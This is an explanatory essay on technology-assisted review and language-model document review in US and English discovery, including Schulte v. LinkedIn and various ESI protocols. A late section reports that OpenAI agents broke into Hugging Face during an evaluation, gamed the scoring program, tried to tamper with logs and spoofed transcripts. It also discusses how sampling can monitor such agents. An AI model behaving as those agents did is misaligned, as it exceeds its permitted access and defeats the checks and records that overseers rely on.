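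The objection best supported by case law is that nobody demands such access when people review documents by hand. A requesting party does not usually see the documents a contract reviewer rejected, and Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference's guidance leaves the choice of method to the party that holds the files. Requiring extra disclosure for TAR could also lead some parties to return to keyword searches, as Peck warned in *Rio Tinto*.

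The producing party controls every stage of the measurement, since it labels the training documents, chooses the cutoff and labels the test sample. Suppose a request properly covers 10,000 documents, but the producing party reads it as covering only 6,000 of them. Software trained on that reading finds 80 percent of the 6,000. The party's expert applies the same reading to a blind sample and reports 80 percent recall. If the production includes none of the other 4,000 documents, true recall is 48 percent, but nobody can detect the shortfall from statistics based on the party's own labels.

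The "specific deficiency" rule works poorly against this kind of error, because the requesting party has not seen the documents that would prove the deficiency. The plaintiffs in the chicken litigation could compare productions from several companies, but an employee suing one employer usually has no other production to compare.

In *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* (2018), the legal scholar Seth Endo argues that the process may be unfair if a litigant cannot follow or contest how an opponent selected the evidence, even when the selection is good. The argument has merit, but much of it applies to manual review too. No opponent could have followed the decisions of the 225 lawyers who worked on the Verizon merger. Seeing the software's word weights would not help most litigants, who could much more easily judge a few hundred emails and the labels the other side gave them.

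What a requesting party can learn depends on which documents it gets to see:

| Documents disclosed | Example | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed documents that the producing party's expert calls responsive | *Broiler Chicken* | Poor ranking or careless reviewers | A reading of the request that is too narrow |
| Sample of documents the software excluded | *Valsartan* | Responsive documents left out for any reason | Documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected |
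| Sample of nonresponsive training documents | *Winfield*, *FTC v. Uber* | Careless or narrow labels | Documents the software ranked too low despite good labels |

A modest random sample of the rejected and unread documents, shown to the other side's lawyers under a confidentiality order, would meet most objections from both sides. It costs little and would work equally well for manual and keyword reviews. Making this routine is easier to justify than opening the whole training set, which would expose far more material and lead to disputes over every label.

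Until courts adopt something of the kind, a requesting party has its best chance before the review begins, while the two sides are negotiating the ESI protocol. Yardi had 30 days under its protocol to raise questions about search methods, but raised none in that time. The plaintiffs in *Valsartan* got their 5,000 documents because an order already required the defendant to give timely notice of TAR.

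## Language models that decide responsiveness

Parties negotiating ESI protocols now also have to provide for large language models, which need no seed set. These programs are trained on enormous quantities of text, follow instructions in ordinary English and write answers (ChatGPT runs on one). A lawyer gives the model a written definition of "responsive," while TAR software learns what the word means from reviewers' decisions on hundreds or thousands of documents.

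### Written instructions instead of a training set

Relativity aiR for Review, a commercial product, works this way. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes it from the manufacturer's documentation. A review with such a tool goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers write a prompt, which sets out what the case is about and what makes a document responsive.
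2. They run the prompt on a sample that people have also labelled, look at the disagreements and rewrite it.
3. The software extracts the text of every document and gives it to the model with the final prompt. For each document the model returns a recommendation, quotations from the text and a rationale, meaning a short explanation of the recommendation.
4. People read samples of the results.

Paul Hastings says that aiR gives each document a relevance score and a note on the assumptions or further facts that could reverse the prediction.

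Suppose the lawyers in the promotion case write, "A document is responsive if it discusses whether to promote a female employee." Given Email A, the model should answer "responsive", quote the words about holding her promotion until she is back from maternity leave, and explain that they concern the timing of a woman's promotion. It should mark the email about coupons as not responsive. Nobody has to label either email first. A good model should also distinguish between the two emails that the five-word model scored identically, one about delaying a promotion because of maternity leave and the other warning that this would be illegal. The lawyers could ask it to flag the warning separately.

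The software works from extracted text, so photographs, recordings and bad scans remain a problem. It also has to send the text to a model on Microsoft's cloud service. Relativity states that the service keeps no document data and that nobody uses the documents to train models. ComplexDiscovery advises checking those statements against the contract.

### How the mistakes change

The sample instruction misses at least two kinds of email. One is email about promoting men, which the plaintiffs would want for comparison. Another is a message such as "Nobody on Dana's team moves up this year", unless something in the text shows that women work on the team. Reviewers training a TAR model might mark both kinds responsive without thinking about why, and the software could learn the pattern without anyone having described it. A language model relies on what the lawyer thought to put in the prompt,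 which brings back a weakness of keyword search. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study failed to guess which words people had used. A lawyer writing a prompt mostly does not need to guess words, but still has to anticipate kinds of document.

As with a badly trained TAR model, one mistake in the prompt can affect every document of a certain kind. If somebody notices the mistake, the lawyer can correct it by changing a sentence in the prompt and running the model on the collection again.

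A sample loses much of its value as a test once lawyers have used it to improve the prompt. Suppose a sample contains 40 responsive documents and the first prompt finds 30 of them, a recall of 75 percent. The lawyers read the ten misses and add a sentence to the prompt for each, and the new version finds all 40. If the added sentences describe quirks of those ten documents, the lawyers will report 100 percent recall when recall in the rest of the collection may still be about 75 percent.

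Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates measured recall. If a lawyer tries ten prompts, each with a true recall of 75 percent, and their results on the 40 documents vary independently, the best score will average about 85 percent. Real prompts tend to miss the same documents, so the inflation would usually be smaller. As with repeated tests of a TAR model, the remedy is to measure recall on a new random sample once the prompt is final. Labelling that sample offsets some of the work saved by not needing a training set.

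The rationales don't solve this problem either. A model generates its explanation as it does the rest of its answer, by producing text that plausibly follows what came before, so the explanation may not describe the calculation behind the label. The model might mark an email as not responsive because it is laid out like a newsletter, yet give a sensible reason based on the email's subject matter. A word-weight model is much cruder, but anyone can reproduce its score exactly by adding up the weights.

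The model's explanations make it faster to check documents marked responsive, because a reviewer can see in seconds whether a quoted passage appears in the document and supports the label. But if the model rejects an email because it does not discuss promotions, the reviewer has to read the email to check. Explanations therefore help most with documents wrongly marked responsive and least with responsive documents the model missed, which are what the requesting party worries about. People who label a test sample should decide before they see the model's answer, because reading a confident explanation makes them more likely to agree with it.

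### What the opioid study measured

In Cormack and Grossman's 2026 study of the opioid archive, the commercial language-model tool had a recall of 88 percent, compared with 64 percent for the finished TAR review. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so sampling error does not explain the difference. The finished review fell short because of its human reviewers, who rejected a third of the responsive documents, rather than the ranking software. The reviewers also accepted many documents that were not responsive, giving them a precision of only 39 percent, so strictness alone does not explain their errors.

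The language model did better than contract reviewers at finding responsive documents. It did not clearly do better than older machine learning, since Cormack and Grossman's own method was about as effective after training on 2,000 labelled documents. At 50 documents an hour, that labelling takes about 40 hours. The language model saves that time, minus whatever lawyers spend labelling samples to tune and test the prompt, but 40 hours of a lawyer's time is a small part of the bill on a large case.

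A single expert decided what was correct. If the people who wrote the tool's instructions interpreted the requests as the expert did and the contract reviewers did not, part of the 24-point gap came from better instructions, which might also have helped the reviewers. Cormack and Grossman's interest in their own method is a reason for caution about the finding that the two kinds of software tied. It is less of a reason to doubt the language model's 88 percent, because the model's vendor would have had more motive to exaggerate that figure.

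### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In *The Scaffolding*, Malhotra and Lombardo recall predicting in January 2026 that generative AI would not immediately replace human judgment in responsiveness review. Four months later, LinkedIn disclosed that it was using generative AI in place of human judgment for that review.

Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid Premium service are suing the company in northern California, alleging that it monopolised its market and overcharged them. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave them the 25 search strings it would run over the files of 19 people and disclosed that aiR would then help filter out nonresponsive documents. Eight days later the plaintiffs asked for more information. LinkedIn answered that "there was no seed or training set used" and that aiR was making "final responsiveness calls", according to the court's order as quoted in the New York Law Journal. People were checking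 samples from each category of result. The searches left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from running the search strings first, to make it run aiR over the complete files of all 19 people, and to make it disclose its estimates of elusion, its document error rate and the number of people checking the model's predictions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order she signed on June 30.

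On the first two requests, her main point was that the plaintiffs had objected to search strings in general, not to these 25. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her as writing that their concern "might be warranted" had they shown that the strings were too narrow. She also cited the cost of processing and hosting the files. Two people's files came to about 800 gigabytes, so 19 people's would have come to several terabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and left the plaintiffs free to return to court if they could not agree on changes.

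That is a reasonable way to handle a blanket objection, and it follows *Biomet* and *Livingston*, both of which she cited. It does, however, give up much of the benefit of using a language model. A model may recognise that an email about a "realignment" concerns a demotion, but a search for "demotion" will exclude the email before the model can read it.

Beeler refused the figures for two reasons. First, the parties had agreed to an order on electronic documents that required each side to disclose whether it meant to use TAR to filter out nonresponsive documents. LinkedIn had disclosed its use of aiR, which Beeler described as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". Second, the plaintiffs had not met the "specific deficiency" rule. They had pointed only to the size of the population, 204,444 documents, without showing why it was wrong.

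The first reason is strong, since the plaintiffs were asking for more than they had negotiated. The second is weaker for elusion. Courts disfavour discovery on discovery partly because it is rarely worth its cost, but LinkedIn's reviewers were already reading samples from each category, so sharing the results would have cost very little. The plaintiffs could also have judged from the results how far to rely on them. If LinkedIn's reviewers had read 500 of, say, 184,000 rejected documents and found five responsive ones, the number missed could plausibly have been between about 600 and about 4,300.

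### What the order decided

In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), Peck and Reema Holz, his colleague at the law firm DLA Piper, call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. They see it as an extension of *Da Silva Moore* and infer that parties may use such tools for those decisions without more validation than courts expect of ordinary TAR.

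Peck and Holz acknowledge that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned the machine's final decisions, and suggest that this silence may reflect growing acceptance. That is possible, but a judge normally rules on what the parties dispute, and these parties disputed the search strings, the scope of the files and the disclosure of figures. Paul Hastings states that the use of AI for final decisions was "not the subject of a ruling", and practising lawyers writing in the Law Journal note that Beeler did not say she was approving AI. This narrower reading is better. The order left LinkedIn's workflow in place, and no party had offered evidence about its accuracy.

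Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) dates the agreed order to 2023. The order had a clause on TAR but none on language models, so Beeler applied the TAR clause. Different wording could have led to a different result. Peck and Holz credit LinkedIn's "proactive disclosure", but ComplexDiscovery points out that the agreed order required the May 15 disclosure and that LinkedIn gave the details only after the plaintiffs asked. ComplexDiscovery also notes that Beeler's ruling binds no other court and cites none of Peck's own opinions.

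People could have read LinkedIn's 204,444 documents, whereas nobody was going to read the three million emails in *Da Silva Moore*. At 50 documents an hour, the review would have taken about 4,100 hours, or two people working for a year, and at $25 an hour it would have cost about $100,000 before any second check. Because manual review was possible, the case for letting aiR decide has to rest on the model being cheaper than the people LinkedIn would otherwise have hired and at least about as accurate. The opioid study makes that plausible, but the plaintiffs had no way to find out whether it was true in their own case.

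They may nevertheless have been right not to object. ComplexDiscovery observes that software had been excluding documents unread since the days of predictive coding, so for a requesting party the risk of never seeing a responsive email was an old one. What LinkedIn gave up was the later step in which people read the documents that the software selects and reject some. In the opioid case that step cost the requesting side a third of the responsive documents. Without it, more of the risk falls on the producing party, which may hand over private or irrelevant material that nobody has looked at. (The order does not describe LinkedIn's privilege review, which would catch some of this.)

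LinkedIn's lawyers still have to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g). ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, the inquiry consists of writing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records of both. If so, a lawyer who cannot explain how the team tested the prompt will find it hard to defend the certification, even if the opposing party never sees the test.

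### Protocols written for language models

Other litigants in the same federal district had already agreed to more than the *Schulte* plaintiffs did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission vs. Tesla, Inc* (2025) is an ESI protocol for a case about workers at Tesla's Fremont factory. Judge Corley approved it on February 7, 2025, though its title still includes the word "proposed." In it, Tesla gives notice that it may use TAR or generative AI to judge relevance after a keyword search.

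If either side wants to use such a tool "as a substitute for attorney responsiveness review", the parties must try to agree on the technology, the process and a statistically sound way to measure recall. The producing party must disclose enough for its opponent to negotiate on an informed basis. The protocol doesn't require the parties to reach agreement, and it sets no recall target, but the same clause in *Schulte* would have required them to discuss recall before the review began.

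Under another provision, a party that knows, or reasonably should know, that a document is responsive may not withhold it on the ground that its electronic search missed it. If a Tesla lawyer preparing for trial comes across a damaging email that the model had rejected, Tesla has to produce it.

The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* went much further. A magistrate judge in the district, Robert Illman, entered their agreed protocol on July 7, 2026, a week after Beeler signed her order. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI to review documents must disclose:

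- which model and version it uses, and where the model runs
- how it narrowed the collection beforehand
- which types of document it kept away from the model, and how it reviewed those instead
- all prompts, with any later change marked up within three business days
- how it validated the results, including a random sample of the documents the AI excluded

The sample has to be large enough for a margin of 2 points at 95 percent confidence, and the parties expect elusion to be no more than 3 percent. Recall can still be low within that limit. If a model excludes 190,000 of 200,000 documents and 3 percent of the excluded ones are responsive, it has missed 5,700. Even if all of the other 10,000 are responsive, recall is only 64 percent. Estimating recall as well would better protect the requesting party.

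Minerva26 describes the two orders as opposite instincts in one district, with one judge treating AI review as TAR and the other giving it separate rules. The contrast is real, but it is mainly between two sets of parties. Illman approved what the litigants had agreed, and Beeler held hers to an agreement from before they were thinking about AI review. Neither judge had to decide what rules should apply when the parties have agreed on nothing. (The day after Beeler's order was filed, the same court made Uber hand over a sample of rejected training documents, so its judges are not uniformly opposed to such disclosure.)

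The most valuable item on the *Cerebras* list is probably the prompt. When a producing party reads a request too narrowly, statistics based on its own labels cannot reveal the problem. In a TAR review the narrow reading is spread over thousands of separate decisions, but in a language-model review much of it is written in the prompt. An opponent who sees "whether to promote a female employee" there can object at once that the request also covered men.

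Producing parties have a serious argument against disclosing their prompts. Paul Hastings compares a prompt to the instructions a law firm writes for its human reviewers, which courts generally protect as work product, but considers it unsettled whether prompts get the same protection. eDiscovery Today was surprised that the *Cerebras* parties gave up that protection. The decisions on AI prompts that Minerva26 lists arose outside document review. In two of them, courts protected prompts that a litigant had written. In another, the court denied protection to a person who had used an AI tool outside the attorney-client relationship, and in another, the court made an expert witness's prompts discoverable.

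Lawyers could often avoid the conflict by writing the definition of "responsive" separately from notes about strategy, and disclosing only the definition. The model's rationales raise a similar question about disclosure, because no lawyer drafts them. Paul Hastings thinks courts might order their disclosure in some circumstances. For the reasons given above, the rationales would be poor evidence of how the model works, but an opponent could learn quite quickly how it had applied the prompt by reading a few hundred rationales for rejected documents.

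### *Gormsen v. Meta*

An English tribunal, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, had considered the subject six months before *Schulte*, in *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025). The ruling concerns disclosure in a claim on behalf of an estimated 46.6 million UK Facebook users. Gormsen alleges that Meta abused its dominant position by letting them use Facebook only if they gave up data about their activity elsewhere. Their losses are provisionally estimated at about £3 billion.

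Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure* reports that the tribunal called technology "a curse and a cure" because it produces so many documents but may make them cheaper to review. The tribunal quoted expert evidence on both TAR and language models. According to ComplexDiscovery, which relies on an analysis by the same law firm, the tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. It did not consider the technology experimental or generally inappropriate when it supplements human review and is rigorously checked, but it doubted that language-model tools would scale to a case this complex.

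The doubt may arise because the tribunal normally orders disclosure by specific issues and categories of document. A model would then have to sort each document under many definitions, and someone would have to write and test a prompt for each definition. The number of documents alone should matter less, because it mainly affects the cost.

The tribunal's acceptance is more limited than the result in *Schulte*, because the tribunal had in mind a model that helps people review documents, while LinkedIn's model replaced them except for the samples. It is also more deliberate, since the tribunal considered whether AI review was appropriate and nobody asked Beeler to do so. The English rules also differ on openness. The tribunal repeated an earlier statement that the disclosing party must specify what search it has carried out and why any further search would be unreasonable. That does not expressly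 entitle a claimant to elusion estimates or error rates, but the party that ran the search must explain it before its opponent has found anything missing.

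## What the precedent shows about replacing reading with statistical checks

A lawyer who reads through a client's files finds the responsive documents, judges each one, and learns enough about the search to certify it. A machine can take over one of these jobs without the others. By the time of *Schulte*, software was doing most of the finding and, in some reviews, nearly all of the judging, so lawyers needed another basis for certifying the search.

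### What the machine took and what people kept

| Job | Manual review | TAR, with people reading what it selects | Language model that makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Reviewers, often after a keyword search | Software, often after a keyword search | Keyword search, then the model |
| Judging | Reviewers | Reviewers for the selected documents, software for the rest | The model |
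| Grounds for signing | Supervision of the reviewers | Supervision, and tests on samples | The prompt, tests on samples, and records of both |

People still decide what "responsive" means, by labelling examples or writing a prompt. They also label the samples used to test the result and do most of the privilege review, and lawyers read the documents they plan to use at trial. Peck wrote in 2012 that predictive coding was "not a case of machine replacing humans". That fairly described MSL's seven rounds of training followed by a full reading of the results. It describes *Schulte*, in which people wrote the instructions and read samples, less well.

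Even before TAR, the lawyer who signed for a production was vouching for other people's work. Rule 26(g) never required that lawyer to have read everything, and whoever signed for Verizon's production had to rely on 225 colleagues. With TAR, the lawyer vouches for a procedure and its measured results, and often nobody can say why a particular email was left out. Peck did not think lawyers should have to explain even their own labels. In his 2011 article, he wrote that they might have to show an opponent how they had labelled the training documents, but not why.

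The value of a signature of this kind as evidence depends on how well the tool has been tested. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines New York's rules on court filings that lawyers write with AI. Williams found that the state's legal institutions ask for evidence of how often the tools fail but can't get it, so they rely on training, checklists and compulsory review instead. A lawyer who signs such a filing takes responsibility for it, but the signature doesn't show that she was right to trust the tool. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case from Mississippi, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams regards TAR as the exception, because people have measured how often it fails.

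Replacing reading with software can also mean missing important documents that nobody thought to look for. A reviewer looking for emails about promotions might come across one in which a manager plans to destroy personnel files. Software trained only to find promotion emails could give that email a low score. Temporary reviewers working at 50 documents an hour may not have passed on many such discoveries, but a recall figure would not reflect the loss, however large or small.

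### Why courts could live with the errors

Williams gives three reasons why researchers could measure TAR. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so a measured rate shows whether the standard was met. These reasons explain how courts could measure TAR's errors, but not why they could tolerate them. Courts could do so also because most missed documents did little harm, the opposing party would look for gaps, judges could order more searching, and human review had a poor record.

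Any lawyer on a case can read an email and decide within a minute or so whether it is responsive, but another lawyer may well disagree. In the studies that Cormack and Grossman cite in their 2026 paper, the overlap between pairs of professional reviewers ranged from 16 to 35 percent. In the opioid case, the expert and the contract reviewers agreed on 32 percent of the documents that either of them called responsive. Software trained on the contract reviewers' labels agreed with the expert on 36 percent, but the expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the difference could be chance. Courts could accept such disagreement because emails are short enough for a judge to read a disputed one and decide.

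Sampling worked within the limits that arise when responsive documents are rare, though lawyers often did it badly. Lawyers can only estimate how many documents are responsive, so Williams's statement that in TAR "the denominator is known" is true only of the number collected. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reports in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that parties using continuous active learning have frequently estimated recall from a sample of the unread documents alone. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol does not allow this shortcut.

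An acceptable overall recall rate can also hide poor recall in one part of the collection. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, in *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, give the example of software that works well on emails and poorly on Slack messages. If it finds 85 percent of 9,000 responsive emails but only 10 percent of 1,000 responsive Slack messages, its overall recall is 77.5 percent. Many courts would accept that figure, even if the employees who mattered most to the case communicated on Slack.

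Most missed documents probably do little harm, because the same decision may also turn up in a reply, a forwarded copy or the minutes of a meeting, and the other side can question witnesses about it under oath. But the best-known studies of TAR count documents and do not measure whether the missed ones would have changed a verdict.

Opponents found gaps when they had something to compare the production with. The IRS had the results of earlier keyword searches, and the plaintiffs in the chicken litigation had emails from other companies. After *Schulte*, ComplexDiscovery advised requesting parties to compare what they receive with other sources, track employees whose files are missing, and document missing conversations.

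Guha and colleagues report that, as courts moved from requiring disclosure towards deference, a few also made the process harder to challenge by presuming it was adequate unless the opponent had "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" of a material failure.

David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach warned in 2020 that automated discovery might "breed more abuse, and prove less amenable to oversight" than human review. Guha and colleagues, who quote that warning, strongly support using TAR. They identify several ways to manipulate a TAR review, but think that manipulation would often be difficult and that careful supervision can counteract it.

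Courts could order more searching because the discarded documents were still on a server. Peck reserved the power to order more training, and Francis recommended that three chemical makers restart their reviews. But Buch refused to order another look in the tax case, and the FTC's complaint about Uber reached a judge only days before the production deadline. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2021 that a failure may be discovered only "at the eleventh hour", when it is too late for a proper remedy. They argue that a judge need not wait for a method to fail in the case at hand if strong evidence shows it is unreliable.

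Lawyers probably changed their minds mainly because human review had a poor record. According to Bauer (2018), they were sceptical at first, and supporters of TAR used statistics to argue that it was at least as accurate as exhaustive reading. At a hearing in *Da Silva Moore*, Peck described the aim as a search "significantly better than the alternatives without nearly as much cost". The studies he relied on were stronger evidence against manual review than for any particular software, but that was nearly enough for a court choosing between the two.

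TAR was the first discovery method that researchers compared with manual review using recall and precision. Grossman and Cormack think this led practitioners to assume that only TAR needed statistical checks. Some vendors and commentators then used that assumption to argue for testing TAR software but exempting keyword searches and manual review, even though the comparison had produced evidence that manual review was poor.

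### Auditors and medical reviewers

Financial auditors stopped checking every entry long before lawyers stopped reading every document. *From common sense to expertise* (Power, 1992) is a history of how sampling began in auditing. Early auditors used block tests, checking a run of entries, such as every payment in March, and leaving the rest. The international standard on audit sampling, ISA 530, covers both statistical sampling, which uses random selection and probability theory, and methods that rely on the auditor's judgment.

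Auditors have an advantage over lawyers because a ledger gives the value of each entry. Using monetary unit sampling, auditors can make a $1 million payment a thousand times more likely to enter the sample than a $1,000 payment. A lawyer has no such figure for an email and usually has to read it to learn how much it matters.

An auditor also works for a separate firm. The company being audited pays the fee, which creates a conflict of interest, but the auditor evaluates the sample. In discovery, the producing party usually evaluates its own sample. Scholars have proposed that neutral third parties validate TAR reviews, which would bring discovery closer to auditing.

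Auditors and lawyers both have trouble detecting what is missing from a set of records. An auditor who samples the ledger can discover that the company overstated a payment, but not that it left out a debt. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor has to check other records, such as bills the company paid after the end of the year. Lawyers do much the same when they sample discarded documents or compare one company's production with another's.

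Researchers who combine medical studies use similar ranking software to decide which papers to read. In their 2015 paper, Cormack and Grossman explain that the statistical conclusions of such a review are valid only if the selection of studies is reasonably complete and unbiased. Suppose ten trials of equal size have tested a drug. Eight found a five-point improvement and two found none, so the average improvement is four points. A search that misses those two trials has 80 percent recall, which would be respectable in a lawsuit, but it raises the average to five points.

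Medical reviewers therefore have good reason to be more cautious than lawyers about leaving papers unread. They also have more reason to search well, since they normally want to know whether the drug works. Cormack and Grossman write that the adversarial setting of discovery may give the reviewer "limited incentive to conduct the best possible search". A published medical review also normally describes its search in enough detail for other researchers to repeat it, whereas an opponent in a lawsuit cannot repeat the other side's search because the files are private. Outside checks are therefore more necessary in discovery than in medicine, even though discovery can tolerate more misses.

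### AI systems that produce more than people can read

After the engineering association IEEE published its principles for ethical AI in 2019, two contributors, Nicolas Economou and Bruce Hedin, discussed how practitioners could act on them. They decided to start with one application, legal discovery, as a test case, which led to The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*. The protocol aims to base lawyers' use of AI on "informed trust", by which it means trust based on effectiveness, competence, transparency and accountability.

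Williams also treats TAR as a model, but doubts that courts can evaluate generative AI the same way. Checking an AI-written legal brief may take as much work as writing it. Each brief is also unique, which he thinks rules out the usual statistics. And a single invented case in a court filing is a different kind of failure from missing 5 percent of the documents.

His point about uniqueness is too strong. If a tool has written 10,000 briefs, a law firm could sample 200 of them and count how many cite invented cases. This would give the firm an error rate for that tool on that kind of brief, though a lawyer would still have to check the one she was about to file. His other two objections are harder to answer.

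Neither Williams nor the *Model Protocol* applies the legal experience to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can leave more records than anyone could read. Extending it to the oversight of AI systems is an inference that holds much better for some systems than for others.

Statistical checking works well for a company whose chatbot answered a million questions about deliveries last month. An employee can check an answer in a minute, most mistakes cost no more than a refund, and customers complain about many of them. A random sample of 2,400 answers would give the company a useful error rate. If the company mixed in answers written by its staff and didn't tell the checkers which were which, it could also find out whether the chatbot was worse than the people it replaced.

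For an agent that can move money or delete data, even one mistake may be unacceptable. If ten of its 10 million actions are disastrous, a random sample of 2,400 has only about a 0.24 percent chance of including any of them. A court that accepts 75 percent recall has decided it can do without a quarter of the responsive documents, but nobody would accept missing a quarter of the disastrous actions. Software could rank the actions by how dangerous they look so that people read the worst ones first, but people would still depend on the ranking for the actions they didn't read. It would be safer to limit what the agent can do without permission.

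Sampling also works only if a person can recognise a mistake. Williams points out that a reviewer has to redo the research behind a brief to find an important case it leaves out. A long proof or a large change to a program can pose a similar problem. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, cites research suggesting that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance if the reviewers can't do the checking. It also cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

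The opioid study provides an example from document review. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents that both the language model and the contract reviewers had accepted, the model's recall fell from 88 to 59.5 percent. Adding people to a process doesn't necessarily make it safer, even when they can understand every item. (It can still have other benefits, such as keeping irrelevant or private documents out of the production.)

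One AI system can also check another, and the measures used in TAR are useful for this. Williams describes a test of programs that look for faulty citations in legal briefs. The program that caught the most errors found 83 percent of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The programs were good at spotting nonexistent cases but poor at spotting real cases that a brief had misrepresented. Before relying on such a checker, people still need a set of examples they have judged themselves, including some of the subtler mistakes.

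Old emails don't change when a lawyer samples them, but an AI system may behave differently if it detects a test, or may interfere with the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when they later spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

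According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Three people each reading 50 messages an hour for eight hours a day would get through about 7,200 in six days, or roughly a tenth. Reading a random tenth would be ample for most purposes with emails, but these readers would also need a way to tell which records were genuine.

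Random sampling offers some protection against a system that adapts, because an agent that can't predict which of its actions people will check can't behave well on those alone. But this works only if the agent can't alter the record and people draw the sample after it has acted. Developers can also weaken the check by retraining the system each time it fails. The system may eventually pass without improving on anything the check doesn't cover, as can happen with a TAR review that lawyers test repeatedly.

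A company that checks its own agents also usually has no opponent. The requesting party in a lawsuit has a reason to look for gaps and a judge to complain to, but outsiders may not know what to ask the company for. The Hugging Face investigators had better access than most litigants get, because they worked on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A requesting party rarely has anyone who can give it that assurance.

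### A corrected belief or a cheaper standard

The courts arguably corrected a mistake by beginning to replace a standard that nobody had been meeting with one that people could test. Many lawyers had trusted careful reading to find nearly everything, but the studies showed that it did not. TAR also got lawyers to measure their searches, and Gilbert and Francis extended the checks to manual review and keyword search.

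The less flattering view is that courts accepted a lower standard because it was cheaper. When software makes a search cheaper, a court can let the producing party keep the savings or make it spend some of them on finding more documents, and courts have mostly let the party keep them. Guha and colleagues report that litigants often agree on 70 percent recall, meaning that the search finds 70 percent of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack think good methods can reach 70 to 80 percent under independent assessment. These figures describe what a search can achieve, and nobody has shown that a court can decide a case fairly without the other 20 to 30 percent.

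Grossman and Cormack, whose research helped persuade judges to allow TAR, have become some of the sternest critics of how it is used. They compare much of the e-discovery market to the travelling medicine shows that sold untested remedies, and complain that no one, including the courts, has decided which methods work. They think lawyers should no more have to study the algorithms than patients should have to study a drug's biochemistry. But patients can reasonably take a drug they don't understand because researchers have tested it and a regulator can act against false claims. In discovery, only some methods have been tested, and there is no regulator to act against false claims about them.

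A judge cannot easily fill that gap in a single lawsuit. *Kleen Products* took two full days of evidentiary hearings and 11 further conferences, and still ended without a ruling on which method to use. Grossman and Cormack suggest that judges borrow *Daubert*'s questions about testing and error rates without holding a full hearing each time. Researchers could answer many of these questions once, outside any particular case. The parties would then have to show only that they had used the method properly, and check the result.

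Cost and the weakness of human reading explain only part of what the courts did. The courts also kept the old practice of trusting each party to search its own files, even after they stopped insisting that people read those files. That practice makes courts reluctant to let one side investigate how the other has searched. Partly because of this reluctance, Beeler did not order LinkedIn to share its sampling results, although sharing them would have cost almost nothing.
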